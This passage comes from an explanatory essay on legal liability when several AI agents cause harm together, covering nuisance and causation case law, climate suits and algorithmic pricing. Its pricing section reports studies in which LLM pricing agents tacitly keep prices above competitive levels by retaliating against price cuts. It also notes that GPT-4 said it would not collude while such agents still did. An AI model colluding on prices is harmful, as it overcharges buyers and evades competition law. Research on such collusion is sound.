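| Pause one of the two largest | 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Slowing the fastest agents first gives the same result as the equal limit. A and B come down to 30, which leaves a total of 120, and then all four come down to 25. This protects agents that make few requests, while a percentage cut favours those that asked for more. Pausing A affects only one deployer, but B behaved identically, so the operator would have to choose between them at random or make them take turns. Putting urgent requests first might be better, if the operator could tell which ones were urgent.

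These rules ration a scarce resource and don't require anyone to be at fault, so a deployer that has agreed to one in advance has little reason to treat a slowdown as an accusation. The CME avoided the choice by pausing everyone. A five-second pause in trading does investors little harm, but a server that turns everyone away, even briefly, is having an outage. Whichever rule the operator chooses, the operator should also tell agents when to try again, so that they don't add to the load by resending requests immediately.

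### Who runs a shared monitor?

The booking server's operator is the obvious party to monitor the server's total traffic. A bank can also monitor its own agents. In the Santander proposal, business teams are responsible for the agents, a separate risk team oversees any restrictions, internal auditors check both, and the board is accountable for the whole system.

Responsibility is harder to assign when trouble spreads between companies. The CME's pause covered only its own market. While E-mini futures recovered, many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' starting prices. CME Group later urged regulators to require the same price limits in all connected markets.

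The Consolidated Audit Trail shows that competitors can run a shared system if a regulator makes them, but it can take years. Exchanges and brokers fought over who should pay, and in 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for dividing the costs. Companies whose agents happen to use the same websites may not have a regulator in common.

Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies with the power to investigate and step in. They also warn that anyone who gained control of a central system able to identify and stop every agent could switch off the safeguards or use them against others. Deployers might therefore accept a shared monitor more readily if it could only see total traffic and slow agents down under a published rule. But such a monitor would miss most of the violations Kurady and colleagues describe.

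## How have courts treated harm with many small causes?

If no monitor prevents an outage, the victim may ask a court to make somebody pay for it. Long before computers, judges dealt with acts that were harmless alone but caused harm together, mostly in cases about blocked passages, noise and polluted rivers. These cases belong to the law of nuisance, which covers interference with someone's use of land (private nuisance) or with rights the public shares, such as using a road (public nuisance).

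In the English case of Thorpe v Brumfitt (1873), several people acting independently kept obstructing a passage to an inn, and the inn's owner could not show how much of the obstruction each had caused. Lord Justice James held that the owner didn't need to. He said that one wheelbarrow left in a passage may trouble nobody, but if a hundred people each leave one, the result may be a serious inconvenience, and none of them can defend himself by saying that his own wheelbarrow does no damage.

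In Lambton v Mellish (1894), two rival refreshment sellers played organs to attract visitors to a common, and a man who lived nearby asked the court to stop the noise. Mr Justice Chitty granted orders against both sellers. He held that if two people's acts together amount to a nuisance, and each knows what the other is doing, the victim can sue either of them. Each must then limit his own share of the noise.

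### What did each defendant have to know?

Chitty's rule applies to people who are "aware of what the other is doing". James did not mention knowledge, though anyone using a narrow passage could presumably see the other obstructions. The American scholar William Prosser gave a reason why knowledge might matter. He argued that adding a little pollution to a clean stream may be reasonable, but adding the same amount becomes unreasonable once other people have polluted the stream almost to the danger point.

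Modern courts express the requirement in different ways. In Smith v Fonterra, the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2024) said that a defendant is liable for a public nuisance only if there was a real, foreseeable risk of that kind of harm. Under a jury instruction from the Wisconsin State Law Library, a nuisance is intentional if the defendants know that their conduct is causing it or is substantially certain to cause it, even if they don't wish anyone harm.

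In the four-agent example, each deployer knows only its own agent's traffic, so Chitty's rule would probably not apply to any of them. The rule might apply if the server's operator published the total traffic and the limit. Under Kagan's argument, C's deployer has a complete excuse once it learns that the other agents are already overloading the server, but in nuisance law the same knowledge makes it harder to defend sending more requests.

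### Polluters who blamed one another

River pollution cases developed the rule further. In Blair v Deakin (1887), factories downstream sued a dye works. The dye works argued that its waste was too diluted to do any damage and that other factories had caused the problem. Mr Justice Kay rejected this defence and ordered the dye works to stop, saying that otherwise the polluters "might all laugh at" a victim who could not prove that any one of them had done enough damage alone.

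The Supreme Court of New Zealand also relied on Crossley v Lightowler (1867), another case about a dye works. The owners argued that the river was already so dirty that stopping them would achieve nothing. The Lord Chancellor answered that accepting this argument would let them go on polluting even if the victim later persuaded everyone else to stop. The deployers of C and D are in a similar position, since each could keep using the other's traffic as an excuse.

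Courts have also awarded money in such cases. In the Court of Session's *Flemings v. Gemmill and Others* (1907), Scottish farmers whose cattle had drunk polluted water sued six upstream property owners. The court found that three of the six had each contributed materially to the sewage in the stream. It held each of the three liable for the full £80, although they had not acted together and nobody had measured their separate shares. It also gave them time to propose a way to clean up the stream before it would order them to stop polluting it.

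Nuisance is an awkward fit for the booking server, which is neither land nor obviously a public right. American companies have instead protected their servers with a tort called trespass to chattels, which covers interference with movable property. In 2000, a federal court in California ordered the price-comparison company Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay without permission. Its crawler sent at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, but the judge reasoned that allowing it would encourage other crawlers, and that together they might overwhelm the site. However, eBay had told the company to stop, so its crawling was not innocuous. In Intel v Hamidi (2003), California's Supreme Court limited the tort to conduct that damages or impairs a computer system, or threatens to.

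### Two fires that merge

Outside nuisance, claimants usually have to show that the defendant was negligent, meaning careless in a way the law recognises, and that the harm would not have happened without that negligence (the but-for test). American courts departed from that test when two fires merged and either alone would have destroyed the property.

In Kingston v Chicago & North Western Railway (1927), two fires joined and burned the claimant's timber. Sparks from a locomotive had started one, and the origin of the other was unknown. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss, because otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming the other. But it said the railway might not have been liable if the second fire had started naturally, or had been so much larger that it absorbed the first.

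Minnesota's Supreme Court had taken a broader view in Anderson v Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway (1920). The jury had to decide whether the railway's fire was a material or substantial element in the destruction. The court held that the railway could still be liable even if nobody was responsible for the other fires.

The difference between the two courts would matter if human customers caused some of the load on a server. Suppose C's deployer is careless, customers send the booking site 110 requests a second, and C adds its usual 30. The server would have failed without C. Kingston suggests that C's deployer might escape liability because the other cause is innocent. Under Anderson, a jury could still find that C's traffic was a substantial part of the overload.

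### Necessary for a set that is sufficient

Juries have wide discretion to decide what counts as "substantial". In 1985, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more precise test, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, called NESS, a cause is a "necessary element of a sufficient set", and the set may include only conditions that really existed. Porter and colleagues borrow the test for AI.

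In Wright's main example, seven polluters each release one unit of waste into a stream, and five units are enough to do the damage. None of the polluters passes the but-for test, because the other six units would still do the damage if any one of them stopped. But any five polluters release just enough waste to do the damage, and that group would fall short without any one of its members. Every polluter belongs to at least one such group, so all seven are causes.

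Wright also allowed investigators to divide a large contribution when forming a set. If five units of pollution are enough to cause harm, and one polluter releases five while another releases two, both are causes, because the second polluter's two units and three of the first's make a sufficient set. On the booking server, even an agent that sent only one request per second would be a cause, because its request and 100 of the others' would exceed the limit. Wright's test is therefore little help in deciding which contributions are large enough to matter legally.

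The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, deals with these questions in its Restatement (Third) of Torts. American courts often follow Restatements, although they are not statutes. This one starts with the but-for test, then adds that if several acts would each have caused the harm alone, each counts as a cause, even if one of them was innocent.

The official commentary extends this to groups. In its example, three people separately and carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road, and it rolls over. The commentary counts all three as causes, though none could have moved the car alone and any two would have been enough. The four agents would be in almost the same position if the server failed above 99 requests a second, since any three could overload it. With the usual limit of 100, all four still count as causes, as they do under Wright's test.

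The Restatement excludes trivial contributions, but only when the harm would have happened without them. If a fifth agent sent one request a second on top of the usual 140, its deployer should owe nothing, whereas under the Shapley value it would owe $12,000. If the other agents were sending exactly 100 requests a second, the fifth agent's one extra request would bring the server down, so the exclusion would not apply and its deployer, if careless, could be liable for the whole $120,000.

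### When nobody knows who did it

Sometimes any of several defendants could have caused the damage, but only one did, and nobody can tell which. In Summers v Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. It could have come from either gun, so he couldn't prove that either hunter was more likely than not to have caused the injury. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the shot. Neither could, so the court held both liable.

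The same rule could help the victim if one badly formed request had crashed the server and damaged logs made it impossible to tell whether C or D had sent it. It would apply only if both deployers had been careless. If C's agent had behaved properly, its deployer would have done nothing wrong and would merely be unable to prove that the request came from D.

The rule in Summers becomes harsh when there are many possible culprits. Doctors gave the drug DES to pregnant women, and some of their daughters developed cancer and other disorders years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and many daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In Sindell v Abbott Laboratories (1980), California's Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it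 could prove that it had not made the pills the mother took.

A company with 10% of the market might pay 10% of the damages in every case, including many where another company had made the pills. Over all the cases, it would pay roughly what it would have paid if the maker of each woman's pills were known. New York's highest court went further in Hymowitz v Eli Lilly (1989), holding that a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy was liable even if it proved that a particular woman had taken someone else's pills. The court based each company's payment on the risk it had created to the public as a whole.

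Market shares work for DES because every company sold essentially the same product with the same risk. But one request to a server can create far more work than another, so an agent's share of the requests might be a poor measure of its share of the risk.

### The English asbestos cases

English courts developed their own exception for workers with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, often decades after exposure. Many had worked for several employers that carelessly exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not tell which employer's fibres had caused the disease. *Tort Law* (Mulheron, 2022), a list of leading cases on the legal site BAILII, describes the resulting line of cases as concerning material contribution to risk rather than to damage.

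In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a careless employer could be liable for a worker's illness if it had materially increased the risk of that illness. Otherwise, a worker who could have won against one careless employer would get nothing if there had been two, because the worker couldn't prove which one caused the illness.

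The House of Lords then had to decide how much each employer owed. In Barker v Corus (2006), one of the workers had been exposed while working for two employers and while self-employed. The Lords decided that each employer should pay only for its share of the risk. Since some employers had gone out of business, victims would have to bear part of the loss themselves.

Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, a person with the disease can recover the full amount from any employer liable under the Fairchild rule, although a court may reduce the damages if the victim was also careless. That employer can then seek contributions from the others. Section 3 covers only mesothelioma, so Barker still applies to other claims under the Fairchild rule.

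In Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks (2016), a man had died of lung cancer after several employers exposed him to asbestos. The six employers in court were responsible for 35.2% of his exposure. Full damages would have been £175,000, but the Court of Appeal upheld an award of 35.2% of that, or £61,600. If he had died of mesothelioma, his family could have recovered the full amount from any one of the six.

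In Sienkiewicz v Greif (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied the exception when only one employer was at fault and the rest of the exposure came from the general atmosphere. The employer had increased a woman's risk by 18%. Even a fairly small increase in a background risk can therefore make someone liable, provided they broke a duty in adding to it.

### Who bears the loss if someone can't pay?

As the asbestos cases show, courts that have decided who caused a harm must still decide how much each party owes. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any liable party, which may then seek contributions from the others. Under proportionate liability, each party pays only its share. Neither rule lets the victim collect more than the total loss.

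Suppose the four deployers had all ignored a clear warning that their agents would overload the server, and a court found them all careless. Suppose also that the law allows compensation for this kind of financial loss. The rules would then give these results, using shares of traffic where the law requires the court to divide the loss:

| Rule | A's and B's deployers | C's and D's deployers |
|---|---|---|
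| But-for test, joint and several liability | Up to $120,000 each | Nothing |
| Restatement's test of causation, joint and several liability | Up to $120,000 each | Up to $120,000 each |
| Restatement's test of causation, proportionate liability | $34,300 each | $25,700 each |

If A's and B's deployers went bankrupt, C's and D's deployers would have to cover the whole loss under joint and several liability, or $60,000 each if they split it equally. Under proportionate liability, the victim would recover only about $51,400 and bear the remaining $68,600. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability, and Australian states generally use proportionate liability for financial losses caused by carelessness.

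A court may avoid the choice if it can divide the harm itself. If each factory kills fish in a different part of a river, each can pay for its own damage. An outage is harder to divide.

### One offender among thousands

Paroline v United States (2014) involved thousands of people, and a loss is harder to divide among thousands than among four companies. A man had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, including two that showed a woman when she was a child. Thousands of others had seen images of her, and knowing this caused her continuing harm. She sought nearly $3.4 million from him for lost income and treatment, under a law that required offenders to pay the "full amount" of a victim's losses.

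Her losses would have been practically the same if this one man had never seen the images. The Supreme Court recognised that a strict but-for test would let every offender escape by pointing to the others, but it also refused to make one man pay for harm done by thousands. It held, by five votes to four, that he should pay an amount that reflected his relative role in causing her losses and was neither severe nor token.

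The court suggested that judges consider how many offenders had contributed to the harm, how many images the defendant had, whether he had distributed them, and whether he was connected to the original abuse. It gave no formula for combining these factors. Chief Justice Roberts objected that the law gave judges no way to calculate a defendant's share. Justice Sotomayor would have made each offender liable for the full amount.

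When each offender owes only a small share of the losses, a victim may have to pursue hundreds of cases. Congress responded in 2018 by setting a minimum payment of $3,000 for each offender, up to the victim's total losses, and letting victims choose a single $35,000 payment from a public fund instead. If 10,000 agents contributed equally to a $120,000 outage, each deployer would owe $12, far less than the cost of collecting it.

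### Do the defendants have to have done something wrong?

Most of these doctrines would not help the victim in the original four-agent example. The hunters were careless, the employers in the asbestos cases had broken their duties, and Paroline was a criminal. Courts relaxed the proof of causation partly because it seemed unfair for wrongdoers to escape liability because their victims couldn't resolve the uncertainty about causation. That argument is much weaker against four deployers that kept to the limit.

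A closer case is Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw (1956), in which a foundry worker developed a lung disease from silica dust. Some of the dust came from a machine whose dust nobody then knew how to prevent, and the rest came from machines with badly maintained extraction equipment. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust it should have prevented had materially contributed to the disease, even though the other dust had contributed too. The employer still had to be at fault for some of the dust.

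Nuisance law can cover more cases because liability depends on the effect on the victim. In the American case Boomer v Atlantic Cement (1970), dust and vibration from a cement plant harmed its neighbours. Keating argues in *Nuisance as a Strict Liability Wrong* that the plant was liable because the harm was serious, even if the plant had acted justifiably. The court let the plant keep operating, provided it compensated the neighbours for the permanent damage.

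The Supreme Court of New Zealand likewise decided that someone can create a public nuisance without breaking any other law. The interference must still be substantial and, at least on the traditional test, unreasonable. The judges suggested that people who drive, cook and heat their homes would not be liable, because "give and take" is part of living in society. A deployer might compare its agent to one of these households, but a court might think that four agents each sending at least a fifth of the traffic are more like factories on a river.

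Other forms of strict liability, which can apply even when no one was careless, are narrower. The Restatement applies it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, that are not in common use and carry a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Sending ordinary requests to a booking server would almost certainly fall outside this rule.

### Climate change in the courts

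Climate litigation tests these doctrines on a much larger scale. The campaign group Plan B points out that a claimant must pass the but-for test twice. The claimant must show that the damage would not have happened without human-caused climate change, and that this amount of climate change would not have happened without the defendant's emissions. The second is practically impossible to prove when millions of people and companies contribute.

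In 2019, the Māori climate leader Mike Smith sued seven New Zealand companies, including the dairy company Fonterra, over their greenhouse gas emissions. He relied mainly on public nuisance, and accepted that he couldn't show that the damage would have been avoided without the companies' emissions. *Public Nuisance and Climate Change* (Bullock, 2022), written by one of Smith's lawyers, argues that the tort already has ways of handling many contributors, at least when the claimant wants an order to stop the harm.

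The Court of Appeal dismissed the claim in 2021, reasoning that the older cases involved a limited number of known polluters who were all in court, so an order could stop the harm. The Supreme Court of New Zealand disagreed in 2024, noting that the river cases had often involved other polluters who weren't in court. It thought Smith had an arguable case that companies should answer for their own contributions whatever others did. The ruling allowed the case to go to trial but did not decide whether the companies were liable.

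The companies' share of emissions also depended on whether it was measured nationally or globally. Smith said they were responsible for about a third of New Zealand's reported emissions. The companies replied that others were responsible for at least 99.8% of global emissions. The judges left for trial the question of whether the companies' contributions were substantial and unreasonable. They added that an injunction, an order to change the companies' conduct, might require less precise proof of the connection between conduct and harm than damages would.

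That trial, which was due to begin in April 2027, will not happen. According to Columbia Law School's *New Zealand Legislates Away Climate Tort, Part I*, Parliament voted 67 to 53 on 18 August 2026 to pass a law that bars courts from finding anyone liable in tort for the effects of greenhouse gas emissions on the climate. The law took effect on 24 August. In its original form, the New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response (Tort Liability) Amendment Bill* applied to Smith's case by name and provided no compensation for lost claims. It still allowed people to sue over other effects of emissions, such as ash falling on nearby buildings.

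The government argued that courts should not create a second set of rules for emissions. In the New Zealand National Party's *Government clarifies climate change tort law* (2026), Justice Minister Paul Goldsmith said that the litigation risked contradicting Parliament's existing framework and was making investment uncertain. Existing climate rules remain in force, but Columbia Law School notes that they don't compensate people harmed by climate change.

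In Germany, the Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya asked the energy company RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting his home from a glacial lake. He wanted about €17,000, or 0.47% of the total, to match RWE's estimated share of the world's historic industrial emissions. Dividing the cost this way avoids making one company pay for everybody else's emissions, but it requires estimating emissions over a very long period.

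The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed Lliuya's case in May 2025 because it found only about a 1% chance that a flood would reach his property within 30 years. But it accepted that large emitters can, in principle, be liable for their share of such costs. No court has yet had to apply that principle to a claimant whose home is in enough danger.

Legislators may close this route in Germany too. In May 2026, Bavaria proposed a national law to bar private climate claims over emissions that the authorities had permitted at the time. It had not become law when Columbia Law School reviewed it in August. By contrast, the Hague Court of Appeal held in a 2024 case against Shell that obeying regulations is not a complete defence, although it refused to order a specific cut in emissions. The Dutch Supreme Court heard an appeal in August 2026.

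In the United States, more than thirty climate cases may depend on whether federal law overrides state-law claims. The Supreme Court agreed to consider that question in Suncor v Boulder County. E&E News' *New Zealand shields polluters from climate lawsuits* reported in August that the hearing would open the court's October term. Several Republican-led states have also passed laws against climate lawsuits.

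The British judge Sales (2025), in *Climate change and the future of tort law*, doubts that judges can deal with losses on this scale by changing the law gradually. He notes that courts had several generations to adapt to Victorian industry, and Parliament still had to step in, including with no-fault compensation schemes for injured workers.

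## Is anyone at fault when pricing algorithms raise prices without an agreement?

Pricing is the best-documented case of harm in which no one broke a rule. A seller may normally charge what it likes and look at competitors' prices first. If several sellers let software set their prices, and those prices settle above the competitive level, buyers pay more. But unless one company dominates the market, sellers are generally liable under competition law only if there is evidence of an agreement between them. Economists have studied the problem in simulations, experiments and a real market, and courts have begun to rule on it.

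Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone. Economists also compare actual prices with the monopoly price, which is what one owner of all the sellers would charge.

### Programs that punish a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs compete as sellers in simulated markets. The programs used Q-learning, an older method that needs no prior knowledge of the market. Each program keeps a table with a value for every price it could charge, given the prices all the sellers charged recently. After each round, it updates the entry it has just used:

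new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gives future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes tries one at random.

Each version of the market ran for 1,000 sessions. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. They typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers, but still substantial.

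The retaliation matters because high prices alone can be a sign of poor learning. In older simulations by other researchers, programs with no memory of past prices also charged too much, even though they could not retaliate. A seller would probably soon replace software that overcharged only because it had learned poorly.

The main weakness of these simulations was that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, which would take centuries for a shop that changed its prices once a day.

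### Language models learn faster

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer removed that delay in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) by using models that were already trained. Two GPT-4 agents each set prices for one seller, with instructions to maximise its long-run profit. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer.

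The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. One repeated that profit came first, and the other pointed out that a seller that undercuts its competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but the first set led to higher prices, and to profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026, they repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first set. Each unit cost the seller 1, and the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

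The same market shows why a price cut may not pay. If both sellers charge 1.92, each earns 33.75 a round. A seller that cuts its price to about 1.66 takes customers from the other and earns about 41. But if the other seller responds and both end up at the competitive price, each earns only 22.29. The cut therefore gains about 7 once and loses about 11 in every round of the price war. If the war would never end, keeping the high price is worthwhile when

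δ ≥ (41 − 33.75) / (41 − 22.29) ≈ 0.39

A seller has no reason to cut its price if it values next round's profit at least 39% as much as this round's. But a cut that the other seller never notices is always profitable.

Fish and colleagues tested whether the aim of avoiding price wars affected their agents' prices. They returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Both effects were small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned price wars, so avoiding them probably explains only part of the agents' pricing.

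### Do laboratory markets exaggerate the danger?

Most experiments pair two nearly identical agents in a simple market, which may make collusion unusually easy. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They varied how far ahead each agent planned, how much it knew about its competitor's past prices, and how many sellers there were.

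| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that ignores the future | 10% |
| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
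| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these differences weaken collusion, as we'd expect from comparing what a seller gains by cutting its price with what it loses to retaliation. An agent that ignores the future has no reason to fear retaliation, and one that can't see its competitor's prices can't reliably punish a cut. But a larger model paired with a smaller one colluded almost as well as identical models did, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. The result for three sellers is also a reason not to assume that adding one more competitor will solve the problem.

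The effect of the instructions' wording is less predictable. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under similar instructions without that preference. They suggest that mentioning the future at all may have made the agents think about it more.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, October 2026) reports results from a market where collusion should be harder, because the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Seven older kinds of pricing algorithm mostly competed as theory predicts. Of the 28 possible pairings, including each algorithm against a copy of itself, 25 ended near the competitive price after 10 million rounds. Calvano's results therefore do not apply to learning programs in general.

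Bichler and colleagues found that language models priced differently depending on how they were deployed. Agents that chose a new price every round, after reading the full history of both sellers' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and chose a mix of prices to use over the next 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. In some mixed pairs, one agent kept its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both stayed above cost. Variety among sellers therefore doesn't reliably protect buyers. The researchers also conclude that a regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could miss what makes prices rise.

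### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) offers the best answer to doubts about laboratory markets because it studies a real one, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption across a station's brand, which reflects decisions at head office, to isolate the software's effect.

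In the working-paper version, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only for stations with a local competitor. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations with no competitor should have gained too. In places with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did.

The cause is fairly easy to establish from those figures. Neither station's software raises margins alone, so each adoption passes the but-for test, and the Shapley value divides the increase equally. Either station could also have prevented the increase by not adopting the software, so there is no responsibility gap. But neither station broke a rule. The researchers had no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software company had acted unlawfully.

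Pricing software can also benefit buyers. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition law, summarises the arguments for the software. Some evidence suggests that landlords who use it lower rents faster in a downturn, and in some theoretical models cartel members are more tempted to undercut one another when they have better forecasts. A ban on all pricing software would therefore have drawbacks.

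### Parallel conduct and agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Two rivals that agree to charge $200 for a room have fixed prices. Section 1 allows them to charge the same price if each decides to do so independently, even when each knows what the other is charging. This is called parallel conduct, and it is allowed because a court can't sensibly order a business to ignore its competitors' prices.

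This distinction is harder to apply when competitors buy pricing software from the same company. Several hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip used programs from Cendyn to recommend room prices. Guests sued, alleging that the programs had raised prices and that Cendyn had advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected their claim in August 2025 in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*.

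The guests originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations, which would have been illegal. A lower court found too little to support this, and the guests dropped it on appeal. They kept their other claim, that the separate licences between Cendyn and each hotel harmed competition when taken together.

The judges compared Cendyn to a firm that researches what hotel guests want. Several hotels could buy the same research and raise prices because of it, but each would still want to win customers from the others. None of the licences stopped a hotel from setting its own prices, and the judges said antitrust law gave them no way to assess independent licences "in the aggregate". By contrast, a judge in the nuisance case of Thorpe v Brumfitt was willing to consider the combined effect of a hundred wheelbarrows, even though each was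 harmless on its own.

The judges noted that their analysis might have changed if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared one hotel's confidential information with another. They also left open whether a company restrains trade if it gives someone else binding control over its prices, as it might with an autonomous agent. The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2025 (Law360, *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*), and the Supreme Court declined to take it in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

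Other courts are free to disagree. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) noted that lower courts had reached different results on shared pricing software. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* describes it as an open question whether a claimant can establish a conspiracy just by alleging that each user knew the others were using the software.

### RealPage and the landlords' data

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in 2024, alleging that competing landlords agreed to give RealPage confidential information about rents and leases, and that RealPage used this information to recommend rents to all of them. The guests in the Cendyn case had not alleged that the supplier pooled competitors' confidential information.

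In November 2025, the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement. RealPage would stop using competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents and stop collecting it through market surveys, ProPublica reported. It would also accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government's case against property managers, according to the Justice Department. It would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

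Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* explains that the settlement sets different rules for running the software and training it. RealPage could still train its models on landlords' confidential data that was at least a year old. It could also keep using public prices, which angered some campaigners. One told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

Renters had meanwhile sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026. The companies that settled denied wrongdoing, and the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court had not decided who was right. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor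 Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that one landlord, LivCor, also agreed to pay nine states $7 million. Renters will get some money, but the settlements do not establish that using the software was illegal.

### Laws aimed at shared software

Some states have changed the law without waiting for the courts. California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, public or not, to influence a price. People who use or supply such a method break the law if they do so as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if they coerce someone into adopting its recommendations.

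AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under California's competition law. A claimant must describe facts that make an agreement plausible, but does not have to rule out that the sellers acted independently. This helps claimants with proof more than it changes what the law forbids. Two sellers still have a good defence if they chose the same software independently and nobody coerced them.

New York went further, but only for rented homes. Its law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, applies to software that collects information such as rents from two or more landlords, analyses it by computer, and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord can break the law by knowingly or recklessly following such recommendations, even without communicating with other landlords. A supplier can break the law by helping landlords avoid competing. RealPage sued to block the law before it took effect,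 arguing that it restricted free speech.

These laws remained controversial in late 2026. Terziev and Gulker (2026) criticised the legislation as fragmented and vague in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, published by the free-market Reason Foundation. They argued that software companies and their customers can't tell how to operate without risking penalties. That objection seems stronger against a mix of differing state and city rules than against New York's law alone, which describes fairly precisely what the software must do to be covered.

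### The sellers, the supplier or nobody?

| Approach | Sellers that share software | Their supplier | Sellers with separate software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson v Cendyn | Not liable without an agreement between them | Not liable on the facts alleged | Not liable without an agreement |
| RealPage settlements | Many paid, without admitting fault | Must stop using competitors' current confidential data | Unaffected |
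| California's AB 325 | Liable for an agreement or coercion | Liable for an agreement or coercion | Liable only for an agreement |
| New York's law | Landlords liable for knowingly or recklessly following recommendations | Liable for helping landlords avoid competing | Unaffected |

The common supplier attracts attention partly for practical reasons. It may see data from every seller, much as the operator of the booking server sees all the traffic, and one change to its software affects them all. A court can also look for an agreement through the supplier, since each landlord had a contract with RealPage even if the landlords never spoke to one another. This does not necessarily make the supplier more blameworthy than the sellers, who chose the software and kept the higher rents.

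If there is no common supplier, there may be nobody to hold liable. Fish and colleagues imagine merchants who, wary of breaking the law, ask the model whether it would collude. When the researchers tried this in 2024, GPT-4's answer was no. Several merchants could rely on that answer in good faith, deploy separate agents, and still end up charging too much. A ban on sharing confidential data would not help, because the agents need only the prices that customers can already see.

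The merchants' agents might run on the same model. Its developer would then resemble RealPage in supplying them all, but the resemblance is weak because the developer need not collect their data or recommend any price. A regulator could instead expect each merchant to understand and test its own agent. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026 that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. A merchant's tests would have to include other sellers' agents, since the same agent can compete with one rival and collude with another.

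A law could also penalise high prices directly, whatever caused them. This would be easy to apply in the experiments, because the researchers wrote the demand formula and could calculate the competitive price exactly. A regulator looking at two petrol stations has no such formula, and a high price might reflect expensive fuel, a good location or a lack of other competitors.

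## Who is liable today when AI agents from several companies cause harm together?

Sellers' pricing agents usually affect one another only through the market, but other agents hand each other work. A coordinating agent splits a user's request into smaller tasks and passes them to specialist agents, often from other companies. In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes this arrangement and argues that liability law still assumes a single AI system that some person chose to use. But when company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, no human chose that combination.

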